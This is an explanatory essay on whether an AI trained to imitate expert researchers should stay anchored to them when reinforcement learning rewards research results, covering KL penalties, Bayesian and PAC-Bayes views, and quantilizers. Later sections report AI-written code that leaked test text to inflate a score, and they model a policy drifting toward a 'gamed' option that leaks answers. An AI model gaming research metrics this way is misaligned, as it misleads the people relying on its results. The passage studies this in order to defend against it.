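# Combining imitation of expert researchers with training on research results

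## Research judgment and the two signals that can train it

Research judgment is the ability to choose which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Many researchers call it research taste, but they define it differently. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, include choosing what to read, as well as choosing problems and methods. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, add interpreting results. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, simply mean "deciding what to try".

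A developer can teach an AI system research judgment by having it imitate expert researchers, or by rewarding it when the research it chose turns out well. Some schemes use imitation first and then reward, with a penalty for moving away from what the system learned by imitation. The open question is how strong that penalty should be.

Suppose a lab that trains small language models has the budget for one more training run and must choose among three proposals. One adjusts how fast the model's weights change during training and will probably bring a small gain. Another swaps part of the network for a newer design that several groups have praised. The third deletes a component that nearly every published recipe includes. The lab will see the result of only the proposal it tries.

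An AI system facing this choice has a policy, a rule that gives each option a probability in each situation. Its policy might give the three proposals probabilities of 70%, 29.9% and 0.1%, because experts would pick them at roughly those rates. If the deletion, at 0.1%, would have brought the largest gain, it is an expert blind spot, a good option to which the expert-derived policy gives little or no probability.

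### Expert choices and measured results

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce recorded examples. Here the examples are mostly expert choices, so the method is also called imitation. Trehan and Chopra (2026) illustrate one such choice in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. A project's authors had trained a search agent to answer questions from biomedical papers. Their next step could be to give the agent tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations, or to let human specialists approve and redirect its decisions. They recommended the tools, but Trehan and Chopra do not call that the correct answer. In their small pilot with ten people, 61% of the definite answers across 23 such questions agreed with the project authors.

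A developer can train a model on records like this without running any experiments, because the researchers have already made the choice. Such records are scarcer than the number of published papers implies, since papers mostly leave out abandoned attempts. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed decisions from the change histories of research code. Only about 4% of some 15,000 machine-learning papers yielded a usable record, but these still provided 13,271 decisions, far more than most labs could test by experiment.

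The larger problem is that experts are often wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language-technology researchers which of two ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance. The team's own model, fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and equipped with a paper search, reached 64.4%. The size of the model's lead is uncertain, because the difference is only seven pairs and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgment, but the experts' poor result is harder to dismiss.

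Experts are more reliable on some questions than on others, though. In a test on natural-science experiments, *SciPredict* (2026) reports that experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they judged least predictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they judged most predictable. Recording experts' choices without how sure they were loses this information. Experts also disagree with one another. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The paper estimates their agreement at 77%, even when counting only labels given with strong confidence.

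Reinforcement learning trains a model by raising the probability of choices that earned more reward. The developer computes an outcome reward from the result of the work, such as the drop in a model's error after the proposed change. This reward is closer to what a lab wants, since an idea that experts dislike still earns reward if it works. But training on outcomes is slow and expensive. Lin and colleagues estimate that one ordinary schedule of reinforcement learning would take 25,600 training runs and cost over $16 million.

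Results are also noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random seeds. They estimate that a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would still miss the measured score by at least a fifth of the typical change between one experiment and the next. They chose tasks with low-noise scoring, so messier research is presumably noisier. The strongest human experts in their study first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

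A measured result can also be a proxy reward, a stand-in that can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored proposals by how well a small language model predicted text after a fixed training time. Several times during development, the AI-written changes let the small model see the text it was supposed to predict, which raised its score without improving its ability.

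Citations lie somewhere between the two signals, because they show how a community later judged finished work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a judge model on citations, then using it to reward a second model that proposes ideas. Trehan and Chopra object that citations arrive years late and reflect a lab's visibility more than the quality of its research.

### The combined recipe

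The combined scheme has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on recorded expert choices.
2. Freeze a copy of it. This copy is the reference policy, and it never learns anything further.
3. Let the other copy propose experiments, run them, and raise the probability of the proposals with better results.
4. Subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the learning copy's probabilities move away from the frozen copy's.

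The reference policy and the penalty together form the anchor. Gong and colleagues followed this outline with a small open model. They trained it to imitate the recorded decisions, froze that version as the reference, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4. The reward was another model's rating of how closely each proposal matched what the human researchers did next. Both stages therefore trained the model to match expert choices, and neither used experimental results as a training signal.

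For the third step, Gong and colleagues used a variant of GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Because GRPO compares answers within the group, it doesn't need a second large model to estimate the expected reward.

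Steps three and four combine into one quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all options, of the option's probability under the current policy times the natural logarithm of (current probability ÷ reference probability). If the reference gives option A 90% and option B 10%, a policy that has moved to 50% each has a KL divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. A policy that has moved to 10% for A and 90% for B has a KL divergence of about 1.76 nats.

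The penalty for dropping B entirely is only 0.11 nats, so the anchor does little to stop a policy from always choosing the experts' favourite. It mainly penalizes putting weight on something the experts would rarely have picked.

The KL coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing, the move to 50% each raises expected reward by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.51β, so it is a net gain only when β is below about 0.78. Since that threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, a β from one system is a poor guide to the right β for another.

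*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory and dates its adoption for language models to 2019. At that time, developers usually took their rewards from a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises such a reward without constraint may exploit the second model's errors. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write that the penalty is also meant to keep the model's language from drifting and the model from forgetting what it could do before.

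### Starting point, anchor and update limit

Three design choices can each make a trained system resemble the experts it learned from, and discussions often confuse them. The starting point is the model that reinforcement learning begins with. The anchor is a continuing penalty for distance from a reference. The update limit restricts how far the policy moves in one round of learning, usually by clipping.

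Clipping compares each new probability with the one from the previous round. Once their ratio leaves a set band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, the objective gives no incentive to push it further, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a choice whose probability can rise from 0.01 to about 0.012 in one round. If it kept rising by 20% a round, it would pass 0.5 in 22 rounds, and clipping would not prevent this because it doesn't take the original probability into account. An anchor to a fixed reference penalizes the policy's total distance from that reference, however slowly the policy moved.

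The same KL formula can serve either purpose. If the developer measures it from the previous round's policy, it controls step size, which is the typical use in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

Published systems mix the three freely:

| System | Imitation of worked solutions first | Anchor | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, β = 0.04 | In the formula, but idle |
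| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | Yes, β = 0.001, with a moving reference | Yes |
| *DAPO* | No | No | Yes |

Clipping has no effect in the first row because Shao and colleagues made only one update after each round of sampling, so the old and new probabilities were the same. The middle row comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI skipped imitation because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, but it kept a KL penalty. It also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps over a run of 10,400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift without holding the model close to its starting point.

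All of these systems started from a model that had already learned to predict an enormous amount of human text, including expert writing. The reference model for the KL penalty is often this "base" model, as it was in all of Shah and colleagues' experiments. A result about the KL penalty may therefore concern staying close to general text, and have no bearing on staying close to expert judgment in particular. Some developers use no reference model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance with β set to zero, and Lin and colleagues train their proposer of experiments on an objective with no KL term.

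### What a stronger anchor gains and loses

For the blind spot, suppose one option earns a reward of 1 and every other option earns 0. An exact formula, which also has a Bayesian interpretation, then gives the best policy under the objective. The table shows the probability that this policy assigns to the good option.

| β | Experts gave it 10% | Experts gave it 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
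| 0.25 | 86% | 5% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 96% |

With β at 0.25, the anchor barely hinders a good idea that a minority of experts already favour, but it almost excludes one that experts overlook. In theory, lowering β to 0.1 lets the policy adopt both. But the policy has to try an option before it can be rewarded for it, and if it proposes an option 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 proposals will include that option less than 2% of the time. So a policy that starts with the experts' blind spot can keep it even after the anchor is removed. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that as β approaches zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-rewarded responses among those the reference supports.

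In exchange, a strong anchor keeps runs on proposals that experts find plausible, which matters when each run takes days of computing. It also discourages proposals that score well only because of a flaw in the measurement, provided experts would rarely make them. But the objective can't distinguish these proposals from good unorthodox ideas, which also have a high reward and a low reference probability, so it penalizes both equally.

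The penalty does more harm if departures from expert opinion are often good. Zhong and colleagues compared AI research proposals with the papers that human communities went on to write. In blinded expert review, proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper scored worst. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that these directions were weaker and included few missed opportunities. This gives some support for a strong anchor, but the reviewers were experts, so they would also give poor marks to good ideas that fall in a blind spot experts share.

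Jaffe and Sherburn scored research by its results, which avoids the problem. Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, matched the best human experts while using 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the tasks had fast, clean scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two earlier models on four of the tasks, both models' computing efficiency fell by roughly half. The better model went from about level with the experts, who had seen their scores, to about half their efficiency, although with only four tasks the drop could be chance. None of 540 submissions from 18 models contained a structurally new component. At least on problems like these, models can overtake experts by choosing better among familiar ideas, and a moderate anchor leaves plenty of room for that.

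Several kinds of evidence bear on how strong the anchor should be, and each has a gap. Theory gives the exact best policy for a given reward, reference and β, but it doesn't supply the values that hold in real research. Games produce millions of clear results, so they can show whether a human starting point still limits a system after very long training. Unlike research results, however, a win at Go is never a measurement error, and a game takes very little compute compared with a training run. Experiments with language models on mathematics let researchers vary β while holding the rest fixed, but a computer can check the answers in seconds, and the reference is rarely a model of expert research choices.

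Direct attempts to train research judgment have the right task, but there are few of them. When the reward is agreement with experts, as it was for Gong and colleagues, these attempts cannot reveal the experts' blind spots, because a choice better than the expert's counts as a mistake. Studies of human scientists follow real discoveries over whole careers, and can show whether close training under a mentor is associated with better or narrower work later. But mentors are not assigned at random, and researchers cannot adjust the strength of a mentor's influence as they could adjust a coefficient in training.

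## Theory: the anchored policy as a human prior updated by results

The exact solution to the anchored objective multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the experts' policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The comparison explains much about the anchor, but it is a poor guide to how β should change as results come in, and PAC-Bayes theory is more useful for that.

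### The best policy for a given β

Let p(x) be the probability that the reference policy gives option x, r(x) the option's reward, and q(x) its probability under the policy in training. With Σ for a sum over all options, the objective is

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)]

An appendix to *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short proof of the solution:

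1. Define a candidate policy b(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The constant Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all options, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x) = β ln[b(x)/p(x)] + β ln Z.
3. Put this into the objective. The p(x) terms cancel, leaving J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q, b).

Training can't change β ln Z, because q does not appear in it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So b is the only optimal policy.

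Suppose a lab's model, trained to imitate experts, chooses among three research directions. Experts would choose A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. The average rewards are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C, so C is a blind spot for the experts.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.25 |
| Best at β = 1 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 2.1% | 0.26 |
| Best at β = 0.2 | 33.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 0.48 |
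| Best at β = 0.1 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 94.7% | 0.96 |

At β = 1, perfect training with perfect knowledge of the rewards captures about 1.4% of the possible improvement. Most of the change happens over a narrow range of β. To find where C overtakes B, divide one probability by the other, which removes Z:

b(C)/b(B) = (0.01/0.39) × exp(0.7/β)

This exceeds 1 when exp(0.7/β) is greater than 39, so β must be below 0.7/ln(39), or about 0.19. C passes A slightly earlier, as β falls below about 0.195. In general, the threshold for β is the blind spot's reward advantage divided by the natural logarithm of how many times more often experts choose its rival.

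Because of that logarithm, the threshold falls slowly as C becomes rarer. If experts chose C one time in a million, it would fall only to about 0.054. The size of the advantage has a greater effect, and reducing it from 0.7 to 0.07 lowers the threshold tenfold, from 0.19 to 0.019. The formula also leaves out the need to try C first, which at one in a million takes about a million proposals on average.

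If the expert probability of C is exactly zero, the anchored policy never chooses C at any β above zero, because zero times exp(1/β) is still zero. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that putting any positive probability on such an option makes the KL divergence, and therefore the penalty, infinite.

When the options are a known list, a developer can avoid exact zeros by adding one to the count of every option before computing frequencies. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses this imitation rule. If none of 1,000 recorded choices among three directions is C, the rule gives C a probability of about 0.1%, and C overtakes B once β falls below about 0.12. Language models rarely have exact zeros because they normally give every possible text some positive probability. But the probability of a proposal that no expert would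 write may be so small that the model will never produce it.

### Why this is Bayes' rule, and why training is inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reach the same policy by a different route. In the example it goes as follows, with β = 0.2:

1. Shift the rewards so that none is above zero. Subtracting 1.0 gives −0.8, −0.7 and 0. The best policy stays the same, because the shift multiplies every option's weight by the same factor.
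2. Imagine a yes-or-no event called "optimal", and define its probability given option x as exp(r(x)/β). That is 0.018 for A, 0.030 for B and 1 for C.
3. Use the reference probability p(x) as the prior probability of x.
4. Apply Bayes' rule: P(x given optimal) = P(optimal given x) × p(x) / P(optimal).
5. Substitute the definitions, which gives p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, the formula for b(x).

For C, the numerator is 1 × 0.01. The denominator is the sum of the same product for all three directions, 0.0110 + 0.0118 + 0.01. Dividing gives 30.5%, as in the table.

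With three directions anyone can do this sum. A language model can write an astronomical number of proposals, so nobody can compute Z. Variational inference is the standard way round such a problem. It searches among the distributions that a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior, which is the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. Korbak and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a search of this kind:

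ln P(optimal) = ln Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β)

= ln Σ q(x) × [p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / q(x)]

≥ Σ q(x) ln[p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / q(x)]

= (expected reward)/β − KL(q, p)

The second line multiplies and divides by q(x). The third uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The last line separates the terms, and multiplying it by β gives the anchored objective. Training therefore raises a lower bound on ln P(optimal). The gap between the bound and ln P(optimal) is KL(q, b), so raising the bound moves the policy q closer to the posterior b.

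In the example, with β = 0.2, always choosing the best direction, C, scores lower than copying the experts. A policy that always chooses C gets the full reward of 1.0, but the penalty of 0.2 × ln(100), or 0.92, reduces its score to 0.079. The experts' own policy scores 0.247, and the best policy under this objective scores 0.316.

A developer whose real target is the posterior can reach it without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and runs many copies of it on a task. At intervals, the method drops the copies with poor predicted rewards and duplicates the promising ones. It outperformed GRPO training on three benchmark environments, including one of simulated science tasks, once it had enough compute. But it can only duplicate what the model has already proposed, so a lab would need around 100 copies before one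 was likely to try C.

### What happens without the penalty

Without the KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring option. Any probability on the second-best option lowers the average score, so training removes it. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even if the model tries every option and the reward is exactly right.

Whether collapsing onto C is a fault depends on how the lab uses the policy. If C is the best direction and the lab can pursue only one, it should choose C. But a lab usually wants a series of proposals, and a collapsed policy will keep proposing C after the lab has finished it. The formula assumes that a direction gives the same reward every time, which is seldom true of a discovery.

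*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the anchored optimum gives every option a positive probability if the reference does, and presents this as protection against mode collapse. But that probability can be very small. In the example, B's share is about 0.003% at β = 0.05. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates pressure toward collapse, and that the KL term only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so. Its alternative divides each reward by the policy's probability of that outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. With this method and no anchor, the three directions would get 13%, 20% and 67%, regardless of what the experts thought of them.

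Korbak and colleagues go further and credit the divergence with the success of training with a KL term, because reward maximization without that term degrades a language model, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Later reports of better performance with β set to zero are evidence against this as a general rule. They fit the claim better if they come from tasks that need only one correct answer.

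### Where the Bayesian comparison breaks down

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a hypothesis is true, and it comes from a model of how the data arise. Korbak and colleagues instead get the term exp(reward/β) by defining the "optimal" event to have that probability, and no experiment determines β. A reward of 1.0 from one noisy run therefore moves the best policy as far as an average of 1.0 over fifty runs, although the fifty runs are far better evidence. They acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing settings.

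A prior learned from experts' choices can hide their uncertainty. Suppose every expert thinks B has a 50% chance of being the best research direction, C 40% and A 10%. They would all choose B, and a model that imitated them would give C almost no probability. The anchor would then pull the system towards more confidence in B than any expert had. When the training data contain only experts' choices, I think it is better to use a weaker anchor or to add records of how sure the experts were.

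A fixed β also limits how much the evidence can change the policy. In Bayesian inference, each independent result multiplies the posterior by another likelihood, so after n results the evidence enters as exp(n × average log-likelihood). Matching this to exp(reward/β) requires β to shrink as 1/n. With β fixed, more experiments make the reward estimates more accurate, but once the estimates are accurate, further experiments don't change the policy. At β = 0.2, the best policy would choose C only 30.5% of the time, however many experiments a lab ran.

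Evidence can accumulate over several rounds of training if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that m rounds at a fixed β give the same policy as a single round at β/m. Starting from β = 1, five rounds give the policy in the table's row for 0.2, and ten give the one in the row for 0.1. But unless each round includes new experiments, the same results are counted again, and a lucky early result gains influence as quickly as a sound one. An option with zero probability stays at zero in every round.

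### Why β should fall as experiments accumulate

A Gibbs posterior has the form prior × exp(λ × measured performance), where λ corresponds to 1/β. The performance measure doesn't have to be a likelihood. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") justify using this form. They bound a policy's true performance in terms of its measured performance and its distance from a prior chosen before the data came in.

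Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, survey such guarantees for learning from records of past choices and rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, one of them is

true reward ≥ measured reward − λ/(8nc²) − [KL(policy, prior) + ln(1/δ)]/λ

Here n is the number of recorded experiments, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and c describes coverage. If past experimenters rarely tried an option, the estimate scales up the few results they got, and 1/c is the largest scaling factor. Flynn and colleagues show that the policy with the best guarantee maximizes measured reward minus KL/λ, which is the anchored objective with β = 1/λ.

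The first deduction shrinks as the number of experiments n increases, but it grows with λ, because a policy that relies on noisy measurements can be misled by them. The second deduction shrinks as λ grows. The two balance when λ is proportional to c√n, so the best β falls as 1/√n and halves when the number of experiments quadruples.

Suppose the lab wants 95% confidence in a policy that always chooses C. The KL divergence is ln(100), about 4.6, and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. After 100 experiments spread evenly over the three directions, c is about 1/3, the best β is about 0.04, and the deductions total 0.58. If C's measured average is 1.0, its true average is at least 0.42, which is already better than B. After 400 experiments, β is about 0.02 and the guaranteed average rises to 0.71. Both values of β are far below 0.19, the point at which C overtakes B.

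If the experiments had followed the experts' preferences, only 1% of them would have tested C, and c would be 0.01. It would then take about 111,000 experiments to get the same guarantee as from 100 evenly split ones. Part of this roughly 1,100-fold increase comes from using a crude bound. Flynn and colleagues also give a bound that uses the variance of the estimates, which would reduce the factor to about 33. Either way, experiments chosen by experts provide little evidence about the options those experts rarely choose.

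Strictly, the lab must fix λ before seeing the data. *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) relaxes this requirement by choosing λ afterwards from a finite list, which adds the logarithm of the list's length to the KL term. A list of 20 values adds about 3 nats.

The KL weight could fall faster than 1/√n if the lab understood the noise in its experiments. In *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023), the ordinary Bayesian posterior corresponds to a KL weight of 1/n. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) describes a case in which a Gibbs posterior is also a Bayesian one, with a noise level estimated from the data. A lab that re-runs experiments to measure their noise, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, has part of what it needs to justify the faster schedule.

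Theory supports lowering β as experiments accumulate better than it supports any particular value of β. Flynn and colleagues found in their experiments that some of the bounds for fixed records were surprisingly tight. The bounds for systems that learn while choosing their own experiments were loose, and the algorithms built on them did noticeably worse than the best alternatives. More experiments remove only chance error, but if the reward measures the wrong thing, lowering β makes the policy follow that reward more closely.

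### How many experiments the anchor saves

Theorists study how many trials learning takes in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. In a contextual bandit, the rewards also depend on a situation that the learner sees before choosing. The sample complexity is the number of trials the learner needs to get within a gap ε of its target.

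Without an anchor, this number grows as 1/ε². *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved that with an anchor it grows as 1/(βε) when ε is small, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 500 trials with an anchor and 10,000 without one.

The anchored policy needs fewer trials because of the shape of its objective. After n trials, the estimated rewards are typically wrong by about 1/√n. A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate can lose an amount proportional to that error, since even a small error may make it choose the wrong option. An anchored policy changes its probabilities only slightly in response to a small error, and near the maximum of a smooth objective, a slight change lowers the value very little. Its loss is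 proportional to the squared error divided by β, or 1/(βn).

The result also covers RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which the learner receives people's comparisons of pairs of answers instead of numerical rewards. The rate is the same, but the number of comparisons needed includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

Coverage affects how many trials the algorithm's first stage needs. In that stage, the learner samples from the reference policy to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then trains an intermediate policy on that estimate and uses this policy to collect the rest of its data. The first stage takes about D²/β² trials, where D² measures how large an error on one option can be when the estimate looks accurate on the reference policy's usual choices. If results on A and B provide no information about C, D² is 1/0.01, or 100,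 and the first stage takes about 2,500 trials at β = 0.2, five times as many as the second. If experts chose C 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the first stage would take about 25,000 trials.

However, the learner needs this data only once, whatever precision it wants afterwards. Also, when options share features, results on familiar ones help predict unfamiliar ones, so a well-chosen reference can reduce D² to roughly the number of features. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a coverage condition that concerns only policies near the reference, but under that condition the coverage term multiplies the total amount of data needed. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this multiplication.

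Later work reduces the dependence on the reference. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a bonus to options the learner has rarely tried. The learner's regret, its total shortfall from the anchored optimum over all trials, then grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. The bound depends not on a coverage coefficient but on the eluder dimension, a measure of how many surprising results a family of possible reward functions still allows. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) also removes the dependence on the eluder dimension for a learner that follows its current anchored policy, assuming that the reference gives every option a positive probability.

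For a plain bandit with K options and T trials, Ji and colleagues found that the anchor slows the growth of regret only when β is above about √(K/T), or roughly 0.1 for three directions and 300 experiments. Above that threshold, regret grows roughly as K/β times a power of log T. Below it, regret grows as √(KT), as it would with no anchor. Their simulations showed the expected change in growth, but used a reference that gave all four options equal probability, so they did not test a blind spot.

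All these fast rates describe convergence to the anchored optimum, which may itself be a poor policy. At β = 1, a learner in the three-direction example can quickly get very close to a policy that earns 0.26 when 1.0 is available. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with logarithmic regret against the anchored objective may do badly on ordinary regret, and that getting within ε of the true optimum still takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

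The saving disappears because guaranteeing a small shortfall in reward requires a small β. A policy that always chooses the best option scores that option's reward minus β ln(1/p), where p is the option's expert probability. The anchored optimum scores at least as much, so its average reward falls short of the best by at most β ln(1/p). To guarantee a shortfall of about ε, the developer must set β to about ε/ln(1/p). Substituting this β into 1/(βε) gives ln(1/p)/ε², which is the slow 1/ε² rate.

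The anchor can still save experiments on the way to the true optimum if the experts are already close to it. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves this for the full recipe, with an imitation of the experts as the reference, in problems that involve a sequence of decisions. The trained policy's shortfall from the true optimum is at most the sum of

- the experts' own shortfall,
- the error left by reinforcement learning, and
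- β times the KL divergence between the experts and the imitation.

More demonstrations make the imitation more accurate, which shrinks the last term and lets the developer use a larger β, and so a stronger anchor. With ten times as many demonstrations, the learner needs about a tenth as many experiments. The PAC-Bayes results, by contrast, justify weakening the anchor as experiments accumulate.

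But the saving depends on the assumption that the experts' shortfall is at most half the precision the developer wants. Experts with a serious blind spot don't satisfy this assumption. In the three-direction example, their shortfall is 0.75, so the theorem guarantees little more than that the trained system will not be much worse than they are.

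## Theory and tests: whether the anchor prevents gaming of research metrics

Suppose a lab scores each proposal by how well a small language model predicts a fixed validation text after five minutes of training. A better network design raises the score and is real progress. The score can also rise without progress, through a lucky random seed, a setting that happens to suit that particular text, or a bug that exposes the model to the text in advance, as happened to Si and colleagues.

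The case for an anchor is that experts rarely propose anything as strange as leaking the answers, so a policy that stays close to them should rarely do so either. How well this works depends on how rare gaming is among experts and how the penalty treats rare choices.

### How closeness to experts limits rare choices

The simplest guarantee comes from the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's alternative to systems that maximize a flawed objective. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of one such system, which is told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the choices experts might make by their measured score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among those at random, in proportion to how often experts would choose each.

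With q at 10%, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the experts to make any given choice. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times theirs, or 1/q times in general, no matter how poorly the score measures what the lab wants. If experts would leak the answers once in a million proposals, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000.

The same limit applies to good ideas. In the three-direction example, experts choose the best direction, C, 1% of the time, so the quantilizer chooses it at most 10% of the time. The guarantee applies to each choice separately, so over ten successive choices with q at 10%, a harmful sequence could become 10 billion times as likely as it would be if experts made the choices.

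A KL limit gives a weaker guarantee, because it restricts an average over all choices and lets individual ones rise a long way. The bound follows from an inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in a proof. For any function f of the choice,

average of f under the policy ≤ KL + ln(average of exp(f) under the reference)

Let A be a kind of behaviour with reference probability p. Set f to ln(1/p) for choices in A and to 0 for all others. The left side becomes P(A) × ln(1/p). On the right, exp(f) averages p × (1/p) + (1 − p), which is less than 2. Dividing by ln(1/p) gives

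P(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

If the experts show behaviour A with a probability of one in a million, the bound on a policy's probability of A is about 12% at 1 nat from the experts and 77% at 10 nats. A policy can come close to either limit by raising the probability of A and lowering the probability of everything else in proportion. The 10% quantilizer is at most 2.3 nats from the experts and shows A at most 0.001% of the time, but another policy 2.3 nats away could show it about 20% of the time.

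Developers usually set β and let the KL divergence follow. To see the effect, add a fourth option, D, to the three directions. D leaks the answers, so its measured reward is 2.0 and its true reward is zero, and experts would choose it one time in a million. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

| β | C (honest) | D (gamed) | Measured average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
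| 1 | 2% | under 0.001% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.17 | 45% | 1.6% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.13 | 66% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 68% | 1.66 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

As β falls, the policy first shifts to C and then from C to D. The true average peaks when β is near 0.13, but a lab that saw only the measured average would see it keep improving as β fell further.

### Rewards with extreme errors

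D's measured reward was only twice that of the best honest option. Some research metrics have no upper limit. If the score is the old running time divided by the new one, a broken program that stops almost immediately can score in the millions.

A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can reach arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

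The proof uses a policy that produces scores above t with probability c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average. Suppose scores originally exceed t with probability 1/t³, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy produces such scores 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. That raises the average by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. At t = 1 million, the average still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Since the policy behaves as before in nearly every case, its true performance hardly changes. In the formula for the best policy, a heavy tail makes the constant Z infinite at every β, so no best policy exists.

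Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true performance grows without limit as β approaches zero. They tested two open reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the base model and gain only about 0.026 in reward.

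That gives little reassurance to a lab that rewards measured results, because a bug in an experiment can produce almost any number. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality, even for reward models. But they show only that the harmful policies exist, and training may not find them.

A lab can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. A research system with capped rewards would likewise get no more credit for a breakthrough than for a good result.

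### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

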